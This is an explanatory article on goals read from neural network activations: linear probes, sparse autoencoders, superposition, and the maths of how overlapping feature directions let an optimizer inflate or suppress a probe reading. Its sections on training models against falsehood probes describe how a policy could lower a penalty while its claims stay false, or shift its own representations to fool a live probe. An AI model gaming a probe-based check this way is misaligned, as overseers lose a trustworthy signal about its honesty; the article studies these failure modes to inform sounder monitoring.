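# Goals Defined by Neural Network Features: Interference and Over-Optimization

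## Reading a goal from a network's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a language model, this vector typically has thousands of entries for each token (a word or part of a word). Many properties of a text correspond to consistent patterns in these numbers, including its language, its subject and, in some models, whether a simple claim in it is true. A goal defined by neural network features is to maximize the strength of one such pattern, as a proxy for the property that the people who set the goal care about. Engineers have used such goals to choose between a model's answers and to train models, and theorists have proposed them for agents that act in the world.

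### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Researchers have not settled on a more precise definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular. The looser definition is enough for defining goals.

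Most of the work on such goals assumes the linear representation hypothesis, on which each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. The activation vector h(x) for an input x is then approximately a weighted sum:

h(x) ≈ a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + … + a_M(x)v_M

Here v₁ is the direction of the first feature and a₁(x) is its activation, or how strongly the feature is present in x. Recognizing that a sentence is in French may take a complicated computation, but the hypothesis is only that the network stores the result as a multiple of a fixed vector. One reason to expect this, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

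A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and networks appear to need many more features than that. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries and whose output layer distinguishes more than 128,000 tokens. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension, but directions that overlap cause interference. When one feature is active, the features that share part of its direction appear slightly active too.

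Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored two of them in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

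### A probe for false claims

One widely used method for finding features is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activation vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the probe's popularity to studies in the late 2010s that looked for syntactic categories or sentence length in a layer's activations.

To build a probe for "this claim is false", for example, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, runs each through the network, and saves the activation vector h at one layer, usually for the last word or the full stop. The researcher then looks for a direction w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for false statements and negative for true ones. A very simple way to get w is to subtract the average vector of the true statements from the average vector of the false ones.

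Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built such probes, with the opposite sign, for three sizes of LLaMA-2, an earlier Meta family. Their training sentences were deliberately plain ("The city of [city] is in [country]"). Probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English word translations with more than 95% accuracy in the two larger models, which suggests that the direction had little to do with numbers. Later work found similar structure in other model families. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that true/false probes were most accurate in the middle layers of every model it tested. One possible explanation for why the structure forms, from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, so a network that separates true from false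 predicts the next words better.

The probe's direction w may differ from the feature direction v. Marks and Tegmark compared the difference of averages with logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, and found that both classified translations about equally well. They then added each direction to the activation vectors of false translations and measured how far the model's verdicts moved toward those for true translations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, using directions fitted to statements about cities and their negations, the verdicts moved 85% of the way with the difference of averages and 33% with logistic regression. They attribute this partly to logistic regression tilting w away from other features that overlap with truth in the training data, which can improve classification but make w a worse estimate of v.

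A probe's accuracy alone therefore shows little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest level requires that the activations contain some information about the property, and the second that a stated kind of decoder can recover it accurately. The higher levels require, in order, identifying the feature's direction, replacing the activations with a reconstruction without disturbing the model, changing behaviour by intervening on the feature, and predicting the effects of changes that the account was not fitted to. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale.

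Sparse autoencoders are networks trained without labels to rebuild each activation vector h as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The encoder computes each feature's activation as ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), and the decoder rebuilds h by adding up the features' directions, weighted by their activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalizes the rebuilding error, and it also penalizes the total activation to keep most features at zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token on average, and the active features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

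Researchers then interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The Claude features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others related to errors in code and to deception. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the deception features, since a model may represent lying just because it is processing a text about lies. A designer can define a goal either by fitting a probe to labels or by picking one of these features, and the resulting formula is nearly the same.

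### The reading as an objective

That formula is

R(x) = w·h(x) + b

A probe computes its reading R by multiplying each entry of the activation vector h by the matching entry of w, adding up the products, and adding b. The target property is whatever the probe's designer wants R to measure, in this case the falsehood of a claim. Some probes, such as the non-linear ones in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), first apply a function φ to h and compute w·φ(h) + b. Others convert R into a probability between 0 and 1. This conversion doesn't change how inputs rank, so an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring input picks the same one either way.

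An editor searching a large archive for errors would want sentences with a high R. A developer who wants a model to write fewer falsehoods would reverse the signs of w and b and maximize the result. The same analysis applies in both cases, with the signs reversed in the second.

A more traditional goal, by contrast, can be defined over discrete state variables. Suppose a household robot's utility depends on one such variable, "door open", which is 0 or 1 by definition. The utility is 1 in every state where the door is open and 0 in every other. A bad sensor might make the robot wrong about which state it is in, but the goal would still be exact. Once the door is open, the robot has nothing left to gain, because the variable cannot exceed 1.

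R has neither property. No variable in the network equals "this claim is false" by definition; there is only a vector of real numbers and a formula that someone fitted to examples. Two statements that a person would consider equally false might get readings of 3 and 8, and an optimizer will prefer the second even though the difference may have nothing to do with falsehood. The meaning of the property also doesn't give the optimizer a stopping point. During fitting, the builder mainly checked that false statements landed on one side of zero and true ones on the other, so the training examples don't establish what a reading of 40 means, if some input can produce one.

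### Why define a goal this way

The main advantage of reading a goal from activations is its lower cost. A program can check the answer to a sum, but a person or a capable model with a search engine must check each factual claim in an essay. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) estimated that grading 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, and web search would have cost about $344,000, while the probes they used instead cost about $3,800. They also argue that a probe is harder to fit in a misleading way than a full-sized reward model trained on the same limited labels, because it has so few parameters. This is plausible, though a small classifier can also learn a misleading pattern if the labels allow it.

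A probe is useful only if the activations contain the information it is meant to read. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reviews work in which probes recovered the truth from a model's activations when its output was false, whether a prompt had told the model to lie or it had produced the falsehood unprompted. Prasad and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model. Probes on Gemma's activations did nearly 15 percentage points better at picking the best of 256 attempted corrections than the scores out of ten that Gemma gave when asked. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma gave its scores without any such training.

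Another motive for reading a goal from activations is that training on outputs rewards responses that look right, so a capable model might learn to produce responses that only look right. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is motivated by the idea that this superficial compliance could be harder when the objective is defined on the model's internals. Whether it is harder depends on what other ways there are to raise the reading taken from those internals.

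### Four routes to a higher reading

We want R to rise because the target property has increased. For example, the editor's search finds "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and R is high because the claim is false.

The reading can also rise because of a property that was correlated with falsehood in the training examples. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements, being simple and uncontroversial, could not separate "true" from "commonly believed". A falsehood probe with that flaw would give a high reading to a surprising but correct scientific result. Text probability can also be correlated with truth. For plain statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85, but for the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France") it was −0.63. *The Geometry of Truth* also fitted probes to probable and improbable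 text. These probes did well on some true/false sets but worse than chance on sets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

In an extreme case, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) fitted a truth probe on trials that all followed a rule in one orientation, so a shortcut predicted the labels perfectly. The probe scored 1.000 at layer 8. On trials with the rule flipped, it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, the complete reverse of the right answers. A new probe fitted to the flipped trials scored 1.000 at those layers, so the information was still there and the original probe had been tracking the shortcut.

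Interference is a separate source of error that doesn't require correlation. Suppose the direction for "this claim is false" overlaps slightly with the directions for rhyming verse and medieval law, neither of which is correlated with falsehood in any data. A true couplet about medieval law would then get a somewhat higher falsehood reading than the same fact in plain prose. On ordinary text the effect is usually small, because few features are active at once. But an optimizer can go beyond ordinary text, and Stevinson and colleagues point out that an adversary can craft inputs that activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. Training examples in which falsehood and the correlated property occur separately can fix errors caused by correlation, but they may leave interference in place, because it depends on how much the directions inside the network overlap.

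The discussion so far assumes a fixed network. If the network is still being trained, the reading can rise because the network's representations change, so that h(x) moves for the same x while w and b stay fixed. This can happen even when the training doesn't use the probe. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a model before and after GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to the same prompt against each other. Fresh probes still predicted the property afterwards, even at layers where their direction had rotated away from the original. At those layers, a probe fitted before the training and never refitted would have been misaligned. Training that rewards the reading adds pressure to this drift, because it reinforces any change in representation that raises the score, whether or not behaviour improves.

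A single run can mix all four, and the reading alone is not enough to distinguish them. An independent check of the claims, for instance by a fact-checker, shows how much of the rise was real. Distinguishing a correlated property from interference also requires measuring which other features were active and how much their directions overlap with w.

### Where a reading enters

The simplest use is a search over inputs. The network and the probe stay fixed, and the optimizer looks for the x with the highest R. Interpretability researchers do a mild version of this when they collect the texts that most strongly activate a feature to help them name it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this practice as one of the two standard ways of interpreting a sparse autoencoder. Researchers usually search texts that people wrote. A search that can freely change individual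 pixels or tokens is much stronger.

Best-of-n sampling is a gentler method, in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest reading is selected. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier method, SWIFT, that picks answers by a reward computed from the model's hidden activations. The model would have written every candidate anyway, which limits how odd the selected answer can be, though this limit loosens when n is large.

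A probe can also label data by sorting existing responses into preferred and rejected ones. A later round of training uses these labels. Even if the probe isn't used during that training, the model still learns whatever pattern the labels follow, including the probe's mistakes.

The most direct use of the reading is to reward a policy, the model being trained. The reading may serve as the reward, a penalty, or a filter on another reward. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses it as a filter. A correctness checker scores each answer, and a probe determines whether the policy keeps that score or gets zero. Some methods go further and put the reading into the loss function, so that training computes exactly which changes in the activations would change the reading.

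When a policy is being trained, it matters a great deal which model's activations the probe reads. *Drop the Act* runs the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applies the probe to that copy's activations. This frozen reader closes off the fourth route, because the policy can affect the reading only through the text it writes, but it leaves correlated properties and interference open. A live reader takes activations from the policy itself while training is changing them, which avoids running a second model but exposes the reading to all four routes.

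## How overlapping feature directions distort a reading

Freezing the reader stops the network's representations from drifting but does not remove the overlaps between its feature directions. How much these overlaps can distort a reading depends on the angles between the directions and on which features an optimizer can easily activate.

### The readout equation

Take a layer with d dimensions and M features, each with a direction vᵢ of length 1, and suppose that h is exactly the weighted sum a₁v₁ + … + a_M v_M. Let t be the target feature, for example "this claim is false". The simplest reading of t is the dot product of h with the target's own direction, with the constant b set to zero. Multiplying out the sum gives the equation that Stevinson and colleagues use to define interference:

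v_t·h = a_t + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·v_t), summed over every feature i other than t

The first term is the target's activation, which the designer wants to measure, and the rest is interference. The dot product vᵢ·v_t is the overlap between feature i and the target. It equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes positive interference, which makes a reading too high, from negative interference, which makes it too low. Positive interference causes false alarms when an editor searches an archive for false claims. If a developer penalizes a model for high falsehood readings, negative interference is the bigger problem, because it can lower the penalty while the claim stays false.

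A fitted probe has a direction w that usually differs from v_t. The target then contributes a_t(w·v_t) to the reading and every other feature contributes aᵢ(w·vᵢ), so the relevant overlaps are between the probe and the features. Shi and colleagues also include a term w·ξ, where ξ is the part of h that the listed features don't account for. This part can be large in practice, as it was for the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders. An optimizer might also raise a reading through ξ, but setting ξ to zero makes the algebra much simpler.

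### Why ordinary inputs cause little trouble

Few features are active at once on ordinary text, and their overlaps with the target have mixed signs, so their interference partly cancels. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) gives √(1/d) as the size of a typical overlap, which is 1/64 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 in such a layer, each with an overlap of 1/64 and a random sign, their combined interference is typically about √100/64, or 0.16. If all 100 overlaps were positive, the interference would be 100/64, or 1.56, which is more than the target adds at strength 1.

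Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this argument into a theorem. The feature directions are random, and the set of k active features is fixed without regard to them. If no activation exceeds 1 and there is no other noise, the chance that any of the M readings is off by ε or more stays below δ as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ)

With 4,096 dimensions, a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula allows 26 active features. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. A sharper estimate based on the same reasoning came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

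The theorem assumes that the active features are independent of the directions, but an optimizer violates this assumption by choosing features because of their directions. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the eight closest to the target each overlap with it by about 0.07. Activating only those eight at strength 1 would add roughly 0.56 to the reading. These estimates come from a calculation using the normal distribution, not from a published result.

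Networks also filter out some interference. A neuron in the next layer can add a small negative bias to a reading and then apply a ReLU. If interference rarely exceeds 0.2 on ordinary inputs, a bias of −0.2 removes nearly all of it from the readings of absent features. The bias also lowers every reading of a present feature by 0.2, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compensated with longer feature vectors.

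This filter works only while the total interference stays below the bias. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that an adversary can coordinate many small activations, each negligible alone, until their sum exceeds the bias. The false activations then pass to the next layer, where the adversary can exploit a new set of overlaps. A linear probe used as an objective lacks even this protection because it has no ReLU, so its constant b shifts all readings equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

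### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network is small enough to work through by hand. Its adjacent directions are 72° apart. In this hypothetical example, the target feature, "this claim is false", is at (1, 0), and its two neighbours are "rhyming verse" at (0.309, 0.951) and "medieval law" at (0.309, −0.951). The other two features are at (−0.809, 0.588) and (−0.809, −0.588). Each neighbour overlaps with the target by cos 72°, or 0.309. The figures that follow are calculated using trigonometry rather than measured in an experiment.

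A true couplet about medieval law activates both neighbours at strength 1 and leaves the target at zero. Adding the two vectors gives h = (0.618, 0). A false statement in plain prose that activates only the target, at 0.618, gives the same h. If the couplet activates its two features at 1.618 each, h becomes (1, 0), which is the vector for the target at full strength.

No classifier that takes only h as input, whether a linear probe or a deep network, can tell these cases apart, because it gives the same output whenever h is the same. More labelled examples wouldn't help, because the same vector would need both labels. The text still shows whether the claim is false, and another layer may too.

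The ReLU filter makes the reading worse in this case. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to remove the interference from one neighbour active at 1. When both neighbours are active at 1, the target's reading is 0.618, and 0.309 remains after the bias is added. The two neighbours interfere negatively with each other, so each has a reading of only 0.191, and the filter sets both to zero. The filtered output therefore shows the false-claim feature as active and the verse and medieval-law features as inactive, when the reverse is true.

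### Decoders that assume sparsity

One could replace the dot product with a decoder that searches for the few features most likely to have produced h. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements, offers several such decoders. Basis pursuit returns the set of activations that reproduces h with the smallest sum of absolute values. For h = (0.618, 0), the sum is 0.618 for the target alone and 2 for the two neighbours, so it returns the target. Matching pursuit starts with the feature that has the highest reading, which is also the target, and subtracts its contribution, leaving a remainder of zero. Both methods mistake the true couplet for a false claim, because one active feature is a sparser explanation than two.

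They would be right more often in a wider layer. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* gives the standard condition: a signal with s active features has a unique sparse explanation if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent. The pentagon meets this condition for one active feature, since no two of its directions lie on the same line. It fails for two, because four directions can't be independent in two dimensions. Garg and colleagues recount that, in general, basis pursuit can recover k active features exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(M/k), if the directions are suitable.

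In the standard theorem, the randomness is in how the directions are chosen. Vompa notes that the proofs then hold for every combination of up to k active features, including one that an adversary picks, so Gorton and Lewis are not quite right that such guarantees cover random conditions but not adversarial ones. An adversary who activates more than k features is outside the guarantee, and several different sets of features may then fit the same vector. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions 120° apart in a plane. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel and h is zero, just as it is when none is active, however strong the activations are.

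Standard sparse autoencoders do less than these decoders. They read each feature in a single step, so Vompa groups them with linear readouts. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can in principle decode features in several steps, so a model might use features packed too densely for such an autoencoder to read. Vompa proposes an autoencoder that repeatedly compares its reconstruction with h and corrects the difference. This design could make a goal defined by one of its features less sensitive to ordinary interference, but it could not separate two inputs that produce the same h.

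### Why no linear probe can avoid every overlap

A probe can avoid some interference by tilting away from features that overlap with the one it reads. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy", two features whose directions overlap in a plane. A cat probe perpendicular to the happy direction reads "cat" perfectly, and a happy probe perpendicular to the cat direction reads "happy" perfectly. In Marks and Tegmark's work, logistic regression similarly tilted away from features that overlapped with truth.

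Tilting stops working once there are so many features that the directions of the non-target features span the space. For the reading to be unaffected by those features, w must satisfy w·vᵢ = 0 for each of their directions vᵢ. But w is itself a weighted sum of those directions, so w·w is a sum of zeros. That makes w the zero vector, which gives zero for the target as well.

In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, a useful probe can be perpendicular to at most 4,095 independent feature directions. If the layer stores a million features in general position, that is about 0.4% of them. The labelled examples influence which ones. Fitting tends to cancel features that vary in the training data, but features that never appear there don't affect the fit, so an optimizer can still use them to change the probe's reading.

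Other features don't distort the reading of a target feature that has a dimension to itself, because none of them has a component along that dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks represented their most important features in dedicated dimensions when the features were not too sparse. A designer would need evidence that "this claim is false" has its own dimension in the network being read.

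Shi and colleagues calculate how much a better linear readout can reduce error when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For the pentagon, reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5, in units of one feature's variance, while the best linear readout gives 3. The best readout is the original one with every reading multiplied by 2/5. This shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor, so an optimizer would rank inputs exactly as before.

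Garg and colleagues prove that for linear probes to work on every sparse input, the number of dimensions in a layer must grow almost with the square of k, the number of active features, whereas Vompa's guarantee for typical inputs needs only growth in proportion to k. They show that in a layer that is too narrow, some probe has at least k features whose interference all has the same sign and adds up to more than the permitted error. An optimizer would look for this kind of combination. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the probe does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold.

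### How small the overlaps can be

The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, among M unit vectors in d dimensions:

largest |vᵢ·vⱼ| ≥ √((M − d) / (d(M − 1)))

For the pentagon, the bound is 0.61, but the largest overlap is 0.81, between features that are not neighbours. An arrangement reaches the bound only if all of its overlaps are the same size, and the pentagon's are not. As M grows, the bound approaches √(1/d). For the output layer of Llama 3 8B, it is 0.0154. According to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, arrangements that reach the bound can hold only about d²/2 vectors, which is about 8 million in 4,096 dimensions. With more vectors than that, some overlaps must exceed the bound.

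A single overlap of 1/65 is usually harmless, but the total over all features is more worrying. Shi and colleagues show that for M features in d dimensions, the squared overlaps between distinct features add up to at least M(M − d)/d. A network reaches this minimum when the feature directions are evenly spread, so that no direction in the space gets more weight than another. At this minimum, an average feature's squared overlaps with all M features, including 1 for its overlap with itself, add up to M/d. With 16 features per dimension, the total is 16, of which 15 comes from other features.

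### The best exploit under a fixed budget

Suppose an optimizer can set the activations to any values, including negative ones, as long as the sum of their squares does not exceed B². Setting the target feature's activation to B and all others to zero gives a reading of B.

The optimizer can do better by using the other features too. Write cᵢ for the overlap vᵢ·v_t, with c_t = 1. The reading is the sum of aᵢcᵢ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is largest when each activation is proportional to its overlap. Elhage and colleagues used this solution to attack their toy networks, and Stevinson and colleagues derive the corresponding one for pushing an input from one class to another. The maximum reading is

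B × √(Σcᵢ²) = B × √(M/d)

for evenly spread directions. The target's activation is only B/√(M/d), so it supplies a fraction d/M of the reading. These two formulas are a calculation from the readout equation, not a published result. With M = 16d, the reading is 4B, four times what the target alone could achieve. The target's own activation has meanwhile fallen to B/4, so it supplies 1/16 of the reading and interference supplies the other 15/16.

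If the directions aren't evenly spread, the result depends on how much the target feature overlaps with the others. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality, which for unit vectors is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including itself. A feature with its own dimension has a dimensionality of 1, and one in the pentagon has 2/5. If the target's dimensionality is D, the best exploit raises the reading by a factor of √(1/D), and the target's share of that reading is D. The vulnerability they measured in toy networks also rose with the number of features per dimension.

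For evenly spread directions, this exploit produces the vector h = B√(M/d)v_t, which points exactly along the target's direction. A decoder that assumes sparsity would report only the target, at 4B, so the problem in the pentagon recurs in any number of dimensions.

Many networks rescale h to a fixed length before using it, so a probe that reads the rescaled vector has a maximum reading. Vompa points out that rescaling changes the signal and the interference by the same factor. An exploit can then score as high as the target alone, but no higher. In the pentagon, the couplet and the false statement would both get the maximum.

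The gain is smaller if activations cannot be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder, because only features with positive overlaps are useful. If they account for half of the squared overlap from other features, the factor at 16 features per dimension falls from 4 to about 2.9, and the target's share rises from 6% to 12%. The actual gain may be even lower, because there may be no text that activates thousands of unrelated features in the right proportions.

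### When faking the target is cheaper than producing it

The result depends heavily on the kind of budget. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute activations to B, instead of the sum of their squares, spreading activation across features doesn't increase the reading. Moving one unit of activation from the target to feature i lowers the reading by 1 and adds back at most the size of their overlap, which is less than 1 unless the two directions lie on the same line. Activating only the target therefore gives the highest reading.

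This assumes that all features cost the same. Suppose instead that a unit of feature i costs pᵢ and a unit of the target costs p_t. Feature i then buys (vᵢ·v_t)/pᵢ of reading for each unit of cost, and the target buys 1/p_t. Another direct calculation shows that using feature i instead of the target pays when

vᵢ·v_t > pᵢ/p_t

With an overlap of 1/64, which is typical for 4,096 dimensions, changing the other feature is the easier way to raise the reading only if changing the target itself by the same amount is more than 64 times as hard. An optimizer that can choose among a million random directions would find one with an overlap of about 0.076, which lowers the threshold to about 13 times. In the pentagon, 3.3 times is enough.

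Whether such ratios occur depends on the task. Suppose that training rewards a model for lower falsehood readings, so that the useful features are those with negative overlaps. If the model has written that Chicago is in Canada, replacing one word makes the claim true, so interference would have to be extremely easy to produce to be the better option. If the claim concerns an obscure date that the model doesn't know, no amount of rewriting will reliably correct it, and any feature that lowers the reading is worth using. Interference can also become useful when a claim is already plainly true. The claim can't become much truer, so an optimizer that continues to lower the reading must do so in some other way.

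Under a Euclidean budget, small differences in how much each feature counts toward the budget have large effects. A small activation of any feature uses almost none of the budget, so an optimizer activates every overlapping feature a little. Suppose there are 16 features per dimension and the target's squared activation counts four times as much as any other feature's. The target's share of the best exploit then falls from 1/16 to 1/61. The Euclidean budget fits an attacker who makes tiny changes to many pixels. A limit on the sum may better describe a writer who can add only a few topics to a paragraph, though nobody has established which kind of budget best describes the training of a language model.

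### Overlaps in trained networks

The figure of 1/64 also depends on the overlaps being random, but in trained networks they reflect the data. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions and placed them side by side when there wasn't room. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. These networks arranged features by how often they occur together, so that the interference between active features was constructive and helped to recover them. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they often appear together. If their overlap is 0.5, activating "December" is the better way to raise a Christmas reading whenever it takes less than half as much effort as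 activating "Christmas" by the same amount.

Overlap between the feature directions for December and Christmas helps on ordinary text, where a passage about December often concerns Christmas, but not on a passage about Christmas in July. Interference between related features is also hard to distinguish from the use of a correlated property, because the correlation in the data brought their directions together.

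Features that rarely occur together can cause the opposite problem by cancelling each other out. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tended to point such features in opposite directions, which adds little to the training loss because the two are seldom active at once. Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which a single number stores two features as h = a₁ − a₂. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, both are present on one input in 10,000. When both are present at equal strength, h is zero, as if neither were there. If a developer penalizes a falsehood reading, a false claim that also activates the feature pointing the other way just as strongly gets a reading of zero and no penalty. An optimizer that searches for low readings can find this combination even if it is rare in the data.

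## Experiments in which optimized inputs exploit interference

An optimizer can exploit overlaps between feature directions without being given the directions. It can calculate how the reading changes with each number in the input, move the input a small step in the direction that raises the reading, and repeat. This procedure, called gradient ascent, activates whichever features raise the reading fastest, including unrelated ones that overlap with the target. Most of the experiments use images or lists of numbers because, unlike words, these can be changed by tiny amounts.

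### Images that maximize a reading

Feature visualization is the clearest example of optimizing a reading. To get a picture of what a feature detects, a researcher picks one unit or direction in an image classifier, starts from random noise, and runs gradient ascent on the pixels until the reading is very high. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains that this basic procedure usually fails because it produces noise and fine repeating patterns that strongly activate the network but that people can't recognize. If the goal were to produce a picture of a dog, the optimizer would get a very high reading without producing one.

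Researchers get recognizable pictures by adding regularizers, which are extra constraints on the search. Some penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes score well. A search can also be limited to images that a separate generative model can produce. These methods all add outside information about what natural images look like, so a recognizable dog is partly a result of the regularizer and doesn't show that the reading is higher for dogs than for noise.

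An odd image can also have causes other than interference. The network may have learned a fine texture that correlates with dogs in its training photographs. Olah and colleagues traced some of the patterns to the architecture, because layers that skip over pixels leave a grid in the gradient. The chosen unit may also not correspond to a single feature.

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built circuits that respond normally to natural images but yield an arbitrary picture under feature visualization. A visualization can therefore be completely unrelated to a unit's ordinary behaviour. They also found that unmodified networks process visualizations and natural images along different paths. These results suggest that a unit's response to natural images is a poor guide to what maximizes it.

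Looking only at natural examples doesn't solve the problem of interpretation. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among the most strongly activating examples about as often for random directions as for trained neurons.

Toy networks make it possible to isolate interference, because researchers know all of their features and can calculate the overlaps.

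### Toy networks with known features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). They then attacked the networks by changing the input, limiting each change to a tenth of the length of an average input. Gradient methods worked badly on very sparse data, because the ReLUs were at zero about 99% of the time and so had no gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from WᵀW, which contains the overlaps between all the features, and kept the one that did the most damage. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed. More training data would not remove this weakness, because superposition is still the best solution for sparse features when the data are unlimited. The team was hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

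Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to networks with 20 hidden units and 100 features to store. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present in the data from always to 10% of the time. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension and were generally more vulnerable. Most of these tests used a different attack, which added a little noise to escape the flat regions and then took one gradient step to increase the total error. With the original kind of attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

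In the one exception to the trend, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged their features in pairs of opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop. A possible reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative. If one feature in a pair is absent, activating the other pushes the absent feature's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The drop suggests that the number of features per dimension matters less than how the network arranges them.

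Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs under attack, which makes the networks harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, since sparse inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to an attacker. They also tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, which trains a network on a mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs altered by an attack. The resulting networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity.

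In the two networks examined most closely, the non-robust one had about twice the mean interference of the robust one. Ordinary inputs activated few overlapping features in either network. Attacks activated many overlapping features at once in the non-robust network, but the robust network's activations stayed sparse.

### Predicting which inputs an attack changes

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could check both a network's readings and the property those readings are meant to measure. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number is evidence for one of several classes. The correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the list into a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. After an attack, the researchers add up the evidence again and count the attack as successful only if the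 network's answer has changed and the correct answer has not.

The score for class c is w_c·h, which is the same kind of reading as a probe's. The hidden vector is h = W_e x. Suppose an attacker wants to move the network's answer from a source class s to a target class t. The paper's first proposition states that, among all changes δ of a given length, the one that most increases t's lead over s satisfies

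δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

A change of δ in the input moves h by W_e δ, so the lead changes by (w_t − w_s)·W_e δ, which is the dot product of δ with the fixed vector W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the √(M/d) result, this dot product is largest for a given length of δ when δ points the same way as the fixed vector. The best attack therefore changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between that number's direction in the hidden layer and w_t − w_s.

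If the class directions are perpendicular and each input number points along its own class's direction, the best attack only adds evidence for t and removes evidence for s, so it can't change the network's answer without changing the correct one. If the directions overlap, the attack can also use evidence for other classes. The paper's appendix gives an example with three classes in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. Adding one unit of evidence for class 2 increases its lead over class 1 by 1. Removing one unit of evidence for class 3 increases the same lead by √2, or about 1.41, so changing the unrelated class is more effective. If the third direction is (1, 1)/√2 instead, changing class 3 doesn't affect the lead.

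Gradient attacks on the trained networks produced changes close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes had a similarity of about zero. Networks with a ReLU and biases on the output gave almost the same results in the two larger settings. In those settings, a method that estimates the gradient by trying small changes reached 0.86 and 0.79.

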